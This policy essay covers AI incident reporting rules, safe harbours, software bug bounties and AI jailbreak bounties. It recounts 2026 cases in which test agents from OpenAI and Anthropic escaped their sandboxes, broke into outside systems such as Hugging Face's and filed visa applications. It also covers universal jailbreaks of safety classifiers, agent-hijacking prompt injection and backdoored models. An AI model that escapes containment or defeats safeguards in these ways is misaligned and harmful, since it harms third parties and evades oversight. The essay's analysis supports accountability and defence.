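*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) examines nine American industries, including nuclear power, dams, medicines and pesticides, for practices that AI policymakers could copy. It finds that a reporting system usually either helps an industry learn from its errors or holds companies responsible for harm. A company that expects a fine is unlikely to volunteer information to the agency that would impose it, so a government that wants both learning and accountability may have to build two systems.

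The choice of agency matters for the same reason. In the nine industries, regulators usually receive mandatory reports, while agencies without enforcement powers tend to run voluntary systems. Regulators may have a reason to discourage reports if they think a large number would reflect badly on them. Wei and Heim call ASRS the "gold standard" for voluntary systems outside a regulator's control, and attribute much of the trust in it to NASA's lack of authority over airlines.

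They also recommend collecting reports from many kinds of people when no one person has all the information. For example, farm workers, doctors, poison control centres and several government agencies each have some of the information about pesticide poisoning. Independent databases of AI incidents already accept reports from the public, but most of the leading contributors to the best-known one come from civil society. The databases also often lack the detail engineers would need to prevent similar incidents.

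Wei and Heim chose industries with well-established reporting systems and looked for best or common practice, so their study is better evidence of how governments build such systems than of which designs prevent accidents. It covers harm that AI systems cause, which leaves out security incidents such as an outsider's theft of a model. Reports of security incidents would need more secrecy than reports of a near miss between two planes, because details of a security flaw can help the next attacker.

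### The escapes of 2026

When Hugging Face announced the attack on its systems on 16 July 2026, it did not know which model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Five days later, OpenAI said the model was one of its own.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is the company's account of what it knew and when. In late May an internal team saw agents using the internet, which they should not have been able to access. On 5 July, after the agents' activity caused an outage, the company opened a security investigation. It repaired the affected service and resumed testing, but the leaders handling the problem did not know about some of the agents' behaviour or understand its significance. Agents got into Hugging Face's systems around 11 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the next day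 investigators connected the activity to the attack Hugging Face had announced.

The victim had already dealt with the intrusion when OpenAI noticed it. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that this was well after the threat was over and the FBI knew about it.

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs in which a model might have reached the internet. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and suspended its cybersecurity tests the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which models had entered the systems of outside organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the incidents to an internet connection left open because of a misunderstanding with the outside firm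 that ran the test environment.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion began | Around 11 July | April, in the earliest case |
| Company identified it | 20 July | 24 July |
| Company told those affected | By 21 July | 27 July, though one organisation proved hard to reach |
| Company told the public | 21 July | 30 July |
| Victims already knew | Yes | No, in the two cases where Anthropic reached them |

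If their own dates are right, both companies moved quickly once they understood what had happened. A shorter legal deadline would have made little difference, because the long delays came before anyone at the companies recognised the problem. An internal report explaining the May observations to the people in charge of security might have prevented the July intrusion.

Anthropic's review also shows how one company's disclosure can help others. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not known about the break-ins, and learned of them because another company had admitted to a separate incident. Meta disclosed similar escapes soon afterwards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

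These disclosures were incomplete. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August and let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, conduct their own investigation. But it limited them to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although its staff had seen warning signs in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, describes these restrictions and adds that Reuters later linked OpenAI to an undisclosed incident in May, in which agents hijacked a German website.

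### The official reaction

State officials acted first. In August, a group of states wrote to OpenAI demanding that it stop the tests that had led to the hacking until it showed that it could run them safely. The Alabama Attorney General's Office then opened an investigation under consumer protection law, and California's attorney general announced one too.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces national consumer protection law, also began an investigation that summer. On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas, each more than 50 pages long, for documents about security incidents and safeguards, according to *Scoop* (Curi, 2026). An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). The agency can act against unfair or deceptive practices, so its case may depend less on the escapes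 than on what the companies had told customers about safety. It has also asked for marketing materials and privacy policies.

In a further disclosure on 8 October, Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public website, one in May and the rest in August. Officials had processed none of them. In response, a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force announced the next day that all AI companies must report and repair such incidents. Aydogan (2026) notes in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* that the announcement named no penalty for companies that fail to comply. But Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes its warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated."

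FTC chair Andrew Ferguson also co-chairs the task force. In American aviation, by contrast, one agency, NASA, collects the reports and another, the FAA, decides on punishment. An AI company that follows the new order has to assume that a consumer protection lawyer may read what it submits.

In Europe, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, which considered them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by early December the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the replies.

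The Commission may be unable to penalise either company, because the AI Act exempts research and the escapes happened during internal tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risk, but some lawyers doubt that the law covers them.

### The lesson for other companies

OpenAI had little to lose by admitting its role. Hugging Face had detailed records of the attack and was looking for its source, and the FBI knew about the intrusion. Discovery was so likely that silence would probably have just delayed the news by a few weeks and added an accusation of concealment.

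Anthropic's disclosure in July is a better test of a company's willingness to report, because the affected organisations had not noticed the incidents. Anthropic's staff, the outside testing firm or the people who ran that firm's systems might have revealed them, but that was far from certain. Anthropic disclosed them anyway, and now faces the same federal and European inquiries as OpenAI.

A rival could reasonably conclude that it should keep quiet. In July, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) predicted that companies that volunteer information would face more scrutiny than those that don't. The rival might also decide not to look for incidents. Anthropic had to search more than 141,000 test runs to find its three, and a company that never searches its records will have none to report.

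There is some evidence against this pessimistic reading. The European requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world, so companies that had disclosed nothing may have received them too. Neither the FTC nor the Commission had fined OpenAI or Anthropic over the escapes by early December. Anthropic reported the visa applications in October, when it already knew that the FTC was investigating. That might mean that investigations don't discourage honesty, or that a company expecting a subpoena prefers to give its own account first.

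OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen its reporting law. OpenAI has already admitted its own failures and would benefit from a law that made its competitors admit theirs, so the request may be both sincere and self-interested.

### What the rules require

California's SB 53 gives frontier developers 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority. But an official from that office said at a hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

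The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm. The theft or alteration of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer that discovered its best model had been stolen or backdoored would therefore have no duty to tell California until someone was hurt, unless the incident also fell into the fourth category.

That category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to produce it and must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena think the Hugging Face attack arguably met the first two conditions but was least likely to meet the third, since it injured nobody and did limited financial damage. They add that a developer often cannot judge the level of risk without the kind of investigation that a report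 ought to start. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define critical safety incidents the same way.

A developer that reports an incident under SB 53 gets confidentiality but no immunity. The act exempts the reports from the state's public records law, though officials can pass them to the legislature, the governor and federal agencies. The maximum fine for failing to report is $1 million per violation. At the August hearing, the chair of the state assembly's privacy committee said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

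The EU's rules cover more incidents and set shorter deadlines. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, gives companies two days to make a first report of a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of model weights, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. A company that reports on time can still be fined, but the Commission must take account of commitments made under the code when it sets the amount.

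| Rule | Deadline | Effect of a prompt report on penalties |
|---|---|---|
| ASRS (aviation) | 10 days | No fine or suspension for an inadvertent violation, with exceptions |
| California SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | No immunity |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No immunity, but the code can influence the fine |
| White House order | Immediately | No protection announced |

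Two federal proposals could replace California's rule. The FRONTIER Act would send developers' reports to the Commerce Department, and the Great American AI Act might suspend SB 53's duty to report for three years. Neither is law, so Congress could still change how the proposals treat a company that reports promptly.

### Whether a safe harbour would reward carelessness

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who follow stated rules. For AI incidents, it might waive the fine for a company that reports within a few days that an AI system has escaped or been stolen. Critics object that a careless company could save money on security, let an accident happen and avoid the fine by reporting it.

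Suppose an escape could bring a fine of $150 million, and an unreported escape has a 5% chance of being discovered. A company that stays silent can then expect to pay $7.5 million on average. A full waiver therefore gives up only $7.5 million of deterrence, because the authorities would rarely have collected the fine.

Better containment might reduce the chance of an escape in a given year by 20 percentage points. When discovery is unlikely, this would save the company just $1.5 million a year in expected fines, so the fine gives it little reason to be careful even without a waiver. If the chance of discovery were 90%, the same precautions would save $27 million a year, and a waiver would remove that incentive. The critics' objection therefore applies mainly to accidents that would be discovered even if the company didn't report them.

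Aviation deals with the problem by excluding accidents from the waiver, which makes sense because a plane crash is hard to hide. An intrusion by an AI model can do real damage without anyone noticing, as happened to Anthropic's victims. If a safe harbour for AI excluded every incident that harmed an outsider, it would exclude some of the reports that officials most need.

A better test would require that neither the victim nor the authorities already knew of the incident, which is close to the rule for cartel members seeking leniency. OpenAI would have failed this test in July, since Hugging Face had already announced the attack, but could have qualified by reporting what its staff saw in late May. Anthropic would have passed for at least two of its incidents.

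The other aviation conditions would carry over more easily. A company that deliberately disabled its safeguards to save money would not qualify, nor would one whose security was so poor that it was unfit to run dangerous tests. A limit like the FAA's five-year rule would stop a company from using the waiver repeatedly. Officials could also waive the fine but still require the company to repair the fault, warn the victims and pay for their losses.

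Even full immunity may not be enough to make a company report an incident, because lawsuits and lost customers might cost it $20 million once the incident became public. At a 5% chance of discovery, silence costs an average of $8.5 million, counting both the fine and these losses, while reporting with full immunity still costs $20 million. To make reporting less expensive than silence, the law would need to add a separate penalty for concealment, of more than $230 million in this example. Without the safe harbour, that penalty would have to exceed $3.2 billion, because reporting would also trigger the fine. California's $1 million maximum is far too low in either case.

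Better detection would reduce the penalty needed. Regular outside audits could raise the chance of discovery, and a developer that expected auditors to read its test records would have more reason to read them first. SB 53's predecessor, SB 1047, would have required yearly audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Senator Scott Wiener, who sponsored SB 1047, believes the bill would have covered the Hugging Face attack.

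Anonymity would be harder to reproduce than the waiver. A pilot who reports to NASA is one of hundreds of thousands, but there are only a few frontier developers, and the details of an escape would often reveal which one was responsible. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymise their reports, which would work best for near misses and minor failures. An engineer could also report a near miss to a neutral agency without naming the employer, much as a pilot does now. Reports of serious incidents would need to name the company, so companies would have to rely on a written promise about how officials could use them.

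A promise not to penalize companies for incidents they report would be most credible if the agency receiving the reports could not issue fines and the law barred it from sharing reports with agencies that can, except in cases of crime or deliberate concealment. The promise would also need to cover failures that companies find by searching old records, or they would have a reason to stop searching. The FAA's deadline runs from the day a person knew or should have known of the violation. Applied to AI, that rule would give companies time to report what they found, but would deny the penalty waiver to a company that had ignored obvious warnings.

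## Bug bounties and the sale of software flaws

Anthropic found its three incidents by searching its own records, but a company's staff cannot think of every place to look. Many software companies therefore offer bug bounties to outsiders who report flaws. These researchers have usually done nothing wrong, so they don't need leniency, but they may be able to sell a flaw to someone who wants to keep it secret. In the disclosure condition, that sale price is part of V, the value of silence.

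### From report to payment

Suppose a researcher discovers that a crafted message can make an Android phone run any code the sender chooses. This flaw is a zero-day, meaning that the software's maker does not yet know about it. The researcher sends Google a report that explains the flaw and how to trigger it.

Google's engineers then triage the report by checking the claim and rating its severity, its likely impact and the quality of the write-up. They also look for duplicates, because two reports that seem different may have the same cause. Most reports never lead to a bug that a product team has to fix, according to *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025).

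A programme usually pays only the first person to report a flaw, so a researcher can spend weeks on a genuine flaw and earn nothing because someone else reported it first. Bugcrowd's *Standard Disclosure Terms*, the default rules on a platform that runs bounties for other companies, also require that the report lead to a change in code or configuration.

If the report passes these checks, reviewers set the reward. Google publishes the maximum for each type of flaw but pays less if the flaw is hard to exploit or the report is poor. Engineers fix the flaw, and the company can then publish an advisory, usually with a number from CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Google paid 632 researchers in 68 countries in 2023, and it paid a record $17.1 million in bounties in 2025, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*.

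### From the same flaw to a broker

The researcher could instead approach an exploit broker, a company that buys working attacks on software and resells them, mostly to governments. Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates, offers $5 million for an attack that takes over an Android phone without any action by its owner, and $5 million to $7 million for the equivalent attack on an iPhone.

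A single flaw rarely earns that much. Modern phones have several layers of defence, as SecurityWeek explains, so an attacker normally needs a chain of flaws that work together. The largest bounty Google had paid by 2022 was $605,000 for a chain of five Android flaws, according to ForkLog. Crowdfense's offer is about eight times as much.

The broker pays more because nobody tells the maker, so the attack keeps working. Sellers may have to accept restrictive terms. For example, the purchase rules of the American security firm Netragard (2010) required exclusivity and gave the firm ownership of both the attack and the information behind it. Once Netragard took ownership, the researcher could not cancel the sale. Netragard paid in three equal instalments over three months and did not identify its buyers. Instalments could protect a buyer if the maker fixes the flaw soon after the sale.

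Brokers' price lists show only what brokers say they will pay. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) ranks these lists below invoices, government statements and well-sourced journalism as evidence of real prices. By that standard, the broker Operation Zero's highest listed offer, $20 million, is weaker evidence than the $900,000 that the security firm Azimuth reportedly received for unlocking an iPhone after the San Bernardino shooting.

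TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege* compares Crowdfense's offers in early 2026 with prizes at Pwn2Own, a contest whose organisers report the winning attacks to the makers of the affected products. The multiples below are the offers divided by the prizes.

| Target | Pwn2Own prize, 2023–24 | Crowdfense offer | Offer as a multiple of the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaining full control of a Windows computer from a limited account | $30,000–90,000 | $100,000 | 1.1–3.3 |
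| Breaking out of a VMware virtual machine | $150,000–250,000 | $500,000 | 2–3.3 |
| Home router | $3,000–25,000 | $50,000 | 2–17 |
| Phone, full chain | $150,000–250,000 | $5–7 million | 20–47 |

These comparisons are rough, because the contest and the broker may have different requirements for an attack. TrendAI, which also runs Pwn2Own, says contest prizes are not its normal purchase prices. Still, the premium for secrecy depends on the target, and for some Windows flaws it is small.

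### Why finders accept the lower offer

Turning a flaw into a finished attack takes time and may fail. Suppose Google would pay $100,000 for the Android flaw and the researcher sees an 80% chance of being paid, so reporting is worth $80,000. To earn $5 million from the broker, the researcher must find several more flaws and combine them before anyone else reports the first one. If that takes $70,000 of work and has a 2% chance of success, the attempt is worth only $30,000.

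The broker becomes the better choice once the chance of success exceeds 3%. A skilled team with a 20% chance could expect $930,000 from the attempt, so money alone would not persuade it to report. The researcher might also sell the single flaw to someone building a chain. Ellis (2026) stresses in *What Is a Bug Worth?* that a defect, a technique for exploiting it, a complete chain and access to a target all have different prices.

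A bounty is also legally safer than selling through a broker. The more closely researchers follow Bugcrowd's rules, the more protection it offers them in a dispute. Someone who sells through a broker may not know who the buyer is, which makes it hard to tell whether the sale breaks export controls or sanctions. The buyer may be a spyware company that sells to repressive governments, which would trouble many researchers even if the sale were legal.

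Researchers who report a flaw to the software's maker can also take public credit, which may help them find work. They can collect a bounty without building a reliable exploit or waiting three months for the last instalment. Nobody knows what share of researchers report flaws to the maker and what share sell them to brokers, because brokers keep their purchases secret.

### How finders respond to price

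Google raised its rewards in July 2024, which provided an unusually good test. The maximum for flaws in its most sensitive systems rose from $31,337 to $101,010, while rewards in the lowest tier stayed the same. Wang and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, examined 957 bugs that 487 researchers reported between January 2023 and December 2024. They also examined two Google programmes whose rewards had not changed.

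Bug reports rose by about 13 a month, or 37%, but the statistical tests could not establish that higher rewards caused the overall increase. The evidence is stronger for the most valuable bugs. Google received three more top-tier bugs a month, and there was no similar rise at the two other programmes.

Economists measure such responses by elasticity, the percentage change in supply divided by the percentage change in price. For bugs of high or critical severity, the average payment rose by 230%, from $2,292 to $7,558, and the number rose by 55%, from 9.9 to 15.3 a month. The elasticity was therefore 0.24. It was 1.34 for reports of exceptional quality and 7.24 for the top tier, although the plausible range for the latter is 2 to 32.

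Google's monthly spending on severe bugs rose from about $23,000 to $116,000, which works out to roughly $17,000 for each additional bug. That is more than twice the new average payment, because Google also paid more for bugs it would have received anyway.

At the new rate, Google would pay about $1.4 million a year for 184 severe bugs. That would pay for two or three engineers at the $557,000 median pay reported for Anthropic. Three engineers would probably not find 184 severe bugs a year in unfamiliar systems, so the bounty looks like good value, though this comparison leaves out the salaries of the people who check the reports, most of which are useless.

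*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016) found that each researcher's chance of finding another bug in the same programme falls quickly. A programme therefore needs a steady supply of new people, which gives a crowd an advantage over a fixed team. The study also found that every new programme drew reports away from existing ones, especially if it paid well.

Something similar may have happened at Google in 2024. The higher rewards did not increase the number of newcomers, but a small group of newcomers were unusually productive. If they had previously worked on other companies' products, some of Google's gain was those companies' loss.

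In 2024 Google closed a seven-year-old bounty programme for flaws in popular Android apps, citing a fall in usable reports, according to *Google Play is axing its Security Reward Program on August 31st*. Reports may have fallen because the apps became safer, or because researchers found better-paid work, since the programme's top reward was only $20,000.

### The flood of automated reports

Wang and colleagues ended their main study in 2024 partly because AI tools changed the market soon afterwards. Anyone can now ask a model to search software for flaws and write a convincing report, even if the flaw it describes doesn't exist.

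In early 2026, the maintainers of curl, a data-transfer tool that runs on billions of devices, were among the first to stop paying for reports, though they continued to accept them. According to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), about 15% of reports to curl had historically been valid. In 2025 the share fell to 5%, while the number of reports reached a record.

The number of reports did not fall after the payments ended, which suggests that many senders wanted something other than money, such as credit. Better AI tools later made the reports more useful, but handling them still takes up the maintainers' time. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder, says the maintainers now spend several hours a day on good reports.

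Larger programmes have also cut back. The Internet Bug Bounty, which several software companies fund to protect open-source code, had paid out more than $1.5 million since 2012. HackerOne, which runs it, paused submissions in spring 2026, according to CSO Online's *Internet Bug Bounty program hits pause on payouts* (2026). About 80% of the programme's payments had gone to people who found flaws and 20% to repairs, a split that makes less sense when flaws are easy to find.

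In March 2026, before it closed anything, Google began to demand stronger proof for some reports to its open-source programme and stopped paying for some minor flaws. Keverenge (2026) explains in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* that many of the AI-generated reports described impossible attacks, while others identified real coding mistakes in places an attacker could not reach.

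The new rules were not enough, and on 1 October Google stopped accepting reports of flaws in the open-source products themselves. It blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid", and promised an update in early 2027 (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). The programme still accepts reports of supply-chain flaws, which could let an attacker insert malicious code into the software that Google distributes.

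Google cut some bounties for its Chrome browser in 2026 but raised those for Android, and it expected its total bounty payments to exceed the 2025 record. The changes make sense if AI has made some flaws much easier to find than others. Google's own AI agents have found more than 500 flaws of one common type in its web applications, so it has less reason to pay outsiders to run similar tools.

### Testing the remedies

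Bug bounty programs can discourage careless reports by charging a deposit and returning it if the report is valid. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026), a study of how measures against spam affect software companies' profits, cites deposits among the recent ideas. The table shows what a sender can expect from a report when the reward is $1,000 and it costs nothing to write.

| Chance that the report is valid | No deposit | $100 deposit |
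|---|---|---|
| 5% | $50 | −$45 |
| 15% | $150 | $65 |
| 50% | $500 | $450 |

So a $100 deposit would deter someone whose reports were as poor as the average curl report in 2025, and would cost a competent researcher little. But it would not deter people who want credit more than money. It would also give the company a reason to reject valid reports, unless a neutral platform held the money. A fair scheme would return the deposit for duplicate reports, since the researcher was right about the flaw.

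Reputation limits admit only researchers whose past reports have mostly been valid. They don't burden honest veterans, but they exclude newcomers, who found many of the valuable bugs after Google raised its rewards. The curl project tried reputation-based approaches, stricter forms and software for detecting AI-written text, but none worked well enough.

A company can test reports more directly by requiring proof that the flaw is exploitable. It can ask for a reproducer, a small program that triggers the flaw, and discard any report whose reproducer fails. CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) describes a similar rule, under which certain reports needed either a reproduction in OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated testing system, or a fix the project had already accepted.

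Someone still has to check the proof. *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026), a study of AI in open-source bug reporting, found that maintainers reject 23.5% of AI-generated reproducers, compared with 5.1% of others. More than three-quarters of the AI-generated ones still pass review, compared with 5% of all reports to curl. These two figures come from different projects, so they only suggest how much a reproducer helps.

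Requiring proof excludes people who have noticed a real weakness but cannot build an attack. It also makes researchers do some of the work that a broker would require, so they have something easier to sell if the company offers too little.

Companies can also use AI to triage reports. The security team for PHP, a programming language for websites, uses a restricted OpenAI model to trace claimed attacks through the code and group reports with the same cause. A person still tries to reproduce every flaw and makes every decision. In *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, Daubois (2026) writes that the team published 15 vulnerabilities between July and mid-October and closed 106 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. The team still had a backlog, and ruling out a false report takes it as long as confirming a true one.

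### The PHP leak

A week after Daubois described that backlog, the PHP project had to release emergency fixes for two flaws that could let a stranger take over a web server. About 70% of websites whose server language is known use PHP, according to Poireault's *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (2026).

A PHP developer noticed the first signs of one flaw in 2024 while fixing a problem found by an outside audit. Nobody then knew how to use the flaw in an attack. Every repair had drawbacks, such as breaking older software, and the security team could not agree on one. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) calls the delay "a structural failure". A report of the flaw in 2024 would probably not have qualified for a bounty that required a working attack.

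Researchers using AI supplied the missing attack two years later.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 August | The security firm Calif and OpenAI separately report the same underlying flaw |
| 24 August | Another firm, Wiz, reports a further way to exploit it |
| 17 October | First recorded attempt at an attack |
| 20 October | A forum user posts the flaws' CVE numbers |
| 21 October | PHP releases the fixes, a day earlier than planned |

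This discovery came from a planned search by a known firm, Calif, which was auditing PHP under an OpenAI programme for open-source software. It did not depend on an open bounty. The dates also show why secrecy may be losing value. Crowdfense offers $500,000 for an attack on Apache, a widely used web server, and the PHP flaw allowed a takeover of Apache servers with default settings. But a broker who bought the attack from its first finder would have paid for a secret that OpenAI reported the same day. PHP fixed the flaw 71 days later, and a seller on Netragard's terms might not have received the last instalment by then.

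The fix took so long partly because PHP had to prepare it with the companies that distribute the software. They agreed to an embargo, a promise to say nothing until everyone could update at once. Every extra participant made a leak more likely. If 20 organisations each had a 1% chance of leaking in any week, the chance of at least one leak in 10 weeks would be 87%.

The embargo failed in several ways within about a day. *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the forum user later said they hadn't known about the restrictions. Calif accidentally published a video of its attack, which revealed more details. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that Chainguard, which had received the fix in advance, then released it to its customers before the official date. Attackers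 could now compare the old and new software to work out what the flaw was, while most users had no fix.

Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, argued that reports of attacks justified the early release. Barnes (2026) replies in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* that those reports do not hold up. However, Arghire (2026) dates the first exploitation attempts to 17 October, three days before the public leak, in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*. If that date is right, someone outside the group had already learned of the flaw or found it independently. Even then, Chainguard's release protected its own customers and increased the danger to everyone else.

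Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on 21 October, and mass attack attempts began soon after the fixes appeared. Whittaker (2026) writes in *PHP had a rough week for security* that a wave of successful hacks was "largely averted". A leak a month earlier might have been much worse, because PHP would not have been close to having a fix.

The developer of a backdoored AI model would face a similar choice about when to tell its customers. If it ran the model on its own servers, it might be able to act faster, since it could withdraw the model without waiting for anyone to install a fix. Copies that people had already downloaded would be more like old versions of PHP, many of which will never receive the repair.

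### Verification as the limit

A higher reward attracts false reports as well as true ones, so it can reduce the number of flaws that a company finds. Suppose a team can check 100 reports a month and receives 100, of which 15 are valid. The company then raises its reward and receives 20 valid reports and 380 false ones, so the valid share falls to 5%, as it did at curl. If the team checks 100 of these at random, it will find about five real flaws, down from 15.

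A filter that removed 90% of the false reports and 10% of the true ones would leave 38 false and 18 true. The team could check all 56 and would find more flaws than it did at the old reward. A company should therefore improve its filter, or hire more reviewers, before it raises the reward.

How well a developer can screen out false reports about an AI model depends on the kind of compromise. Someone who reports a simple backdoor can supply its trigger, and the developer can test the claim in minutes by entering the trigger and comparing the output with responses to ordinary prompts. There is no equally simple test for a secret loyalty, and in Lamerton and Roger's experiment, even auditors who knew what to look for struggled to confirm one. A team would need many trials to judge one such report, and AI tools could produce thousands of plausible accusations.

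The rewards that might persuade an insider would make the problem worse. At $4 million, the sum the engineer in the earlier example needed, even a report with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success is worth $4,000 on average to its sender. A deposit large enough to deter such reports would also deter many honest employees, and a reputation limit would exclude nearly all of them, since most people who witness a compromise will only ever report one. A programme that pays this much would therefore have to require evidence that can be checked independently, as suggested earlier for whistleblower rewards. This rule would exclude some honest people who had only overheard a conversation, so they would need another channel that did not offer a large reward.

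## Bounties for defeating AI safeguards

AI developers also pay outsiders to attack their models' safeguards, and the largest prizes are for universal jailbreaks. Anthropic and OpenAI both run such bounties and focus them on biology, because a model that explained how to make a biological weapon could contribute to a catastrophe.

### Anthropic's contests

Anthropic began with an invitation-only programme in the summer of 2024. Testers attacked a prototype of the company's classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that read users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. A jailbreak counted as universal if it got the model to answer a set number of specific harmful questions.

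Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a bounty program in which 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months trying to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden questions. The company offered up to $15,000 for a single technique that drew detailed answers to all ten, and nobody found one.

The prototype was hard to beat, but the trial could not show how hard. If testers find a universal jailbreak once in every 1,000 hours on average, they have a 5% chance of finding none in 3,000 hours. That calculation assumes every hour is equally productive, although one expert may achieve more in a day than dozens of amateurs in a month. Anthropic also could not practically have sold the prototype, because it refused too many harmless questions and cost too much to run.

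Anthropic improved the system and, from 3 to 10 February 2025, let the public attack a model guarded by it. The challenge had eight questions about chemical weapons, and entrants had to get through all of them to pass. It drew 339 participants, who spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody passed in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their techniques universal and another borderline. It had promised $10,000 to the first entrant to pass and $20,000 to the first to pass with a universal jailbreak, but it chose to pay all four, for a total of $55,000.

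The challenge showed that a determined crowd could defeat the safeguards within a week. Anthropic points out that real attackers would have a harder time. An automated grader told participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal would have to follow the instructions to find out whether they worked. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. Normally it could investigate users who repeatedly triggered them, and update the classifiers when it found a weakness. But criminals can take longer than a week, and they don't tell the developer when they succeed.

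The grader made mistakes too. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% on one question. Anthropic calculated that rerunning the grader would have changed 0.26% of results, and regraded submissions from the two participants who had stopped one question short.

Anthropic has since built a new generation of classifiers. It reports that testers found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts. The absence of a universal jailbreak is weak evidence of progress, because if testers still found one every 3,700 hours, as in the public challenge, they would have a 63% chance of finding none in 1,700 hours. The evidence that the new system is more practical is stronger, since it refuses 87% fewer harmless requests than the old one and adds only about 1% to computing costs.

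### The present offers

In a further round in May 2025, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of classifiers it had not yet released. When the round ended, Anthropic (2025) moved the participants to a new programme for Claude Opus 4, without saying whether anyone had won. It also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks that people had seen on social media and other public forums.

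Anthropic now pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak, under the terms in its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*. Researchers apply through HackerOne, a bounty platform, and sign a non-disclosure agreement. They get a list of harmful biological questions and free access to a model with the same safeguards as Anthropic's latest one. The payment depends on how detailed and accurate the model's answers are.

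In July 2025 OpenAI invited researchers to find one prompt that would make its ChatGPT agent answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers (*OpenAI's Agent bio bug bounty (2025)*). A year later OpenAI (2026) turned its biology contests into an ongoing private programme and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement. The announcement includes no results from earlier rounds.

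OpenAI runs two other bounties. It launched one of them, the Safety Bug Bounty, in March 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). This programme covers misuse of OpenAI's products that may not count as a security flaw. For instance, an outsider might hide text on a web page to hijack a customer's AI agent and make it leak private information. Such an attack must work at least half the time to qualify. The programme pays up to $7,500, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, and excludes jailbreaks.

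The other bounty covers ordinary security flaws, and OpenAI raised its rewards in November 2026. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that the midpoint of the reward range for medium to critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. A critical flaw in a core product can now earn a basic reward of $30,000, or $100,000 if it is exceptional. Bonuses for clear reports and loyalty can bring the total to $172,000.

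| Programme | Highest reward | Who can take part | What earns a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biology | $35,000 | Accepted applicants, under a non-disclosure agreement | A new universal jailbreak that yields detailed biological information |
| OpenAI, biology | $50,000 | Accepted applicants, under a non-disclosure agreement | A universal jailbreak, with smaller awards possible for partial success |
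| OpenAI, safety | $7,500 | The public | Hijacked agents, leaks of company secrets, and ways around account controls |
| OpenAI, security | $172,000 | The public | Flaws in software such as ChatGPT and Codex |

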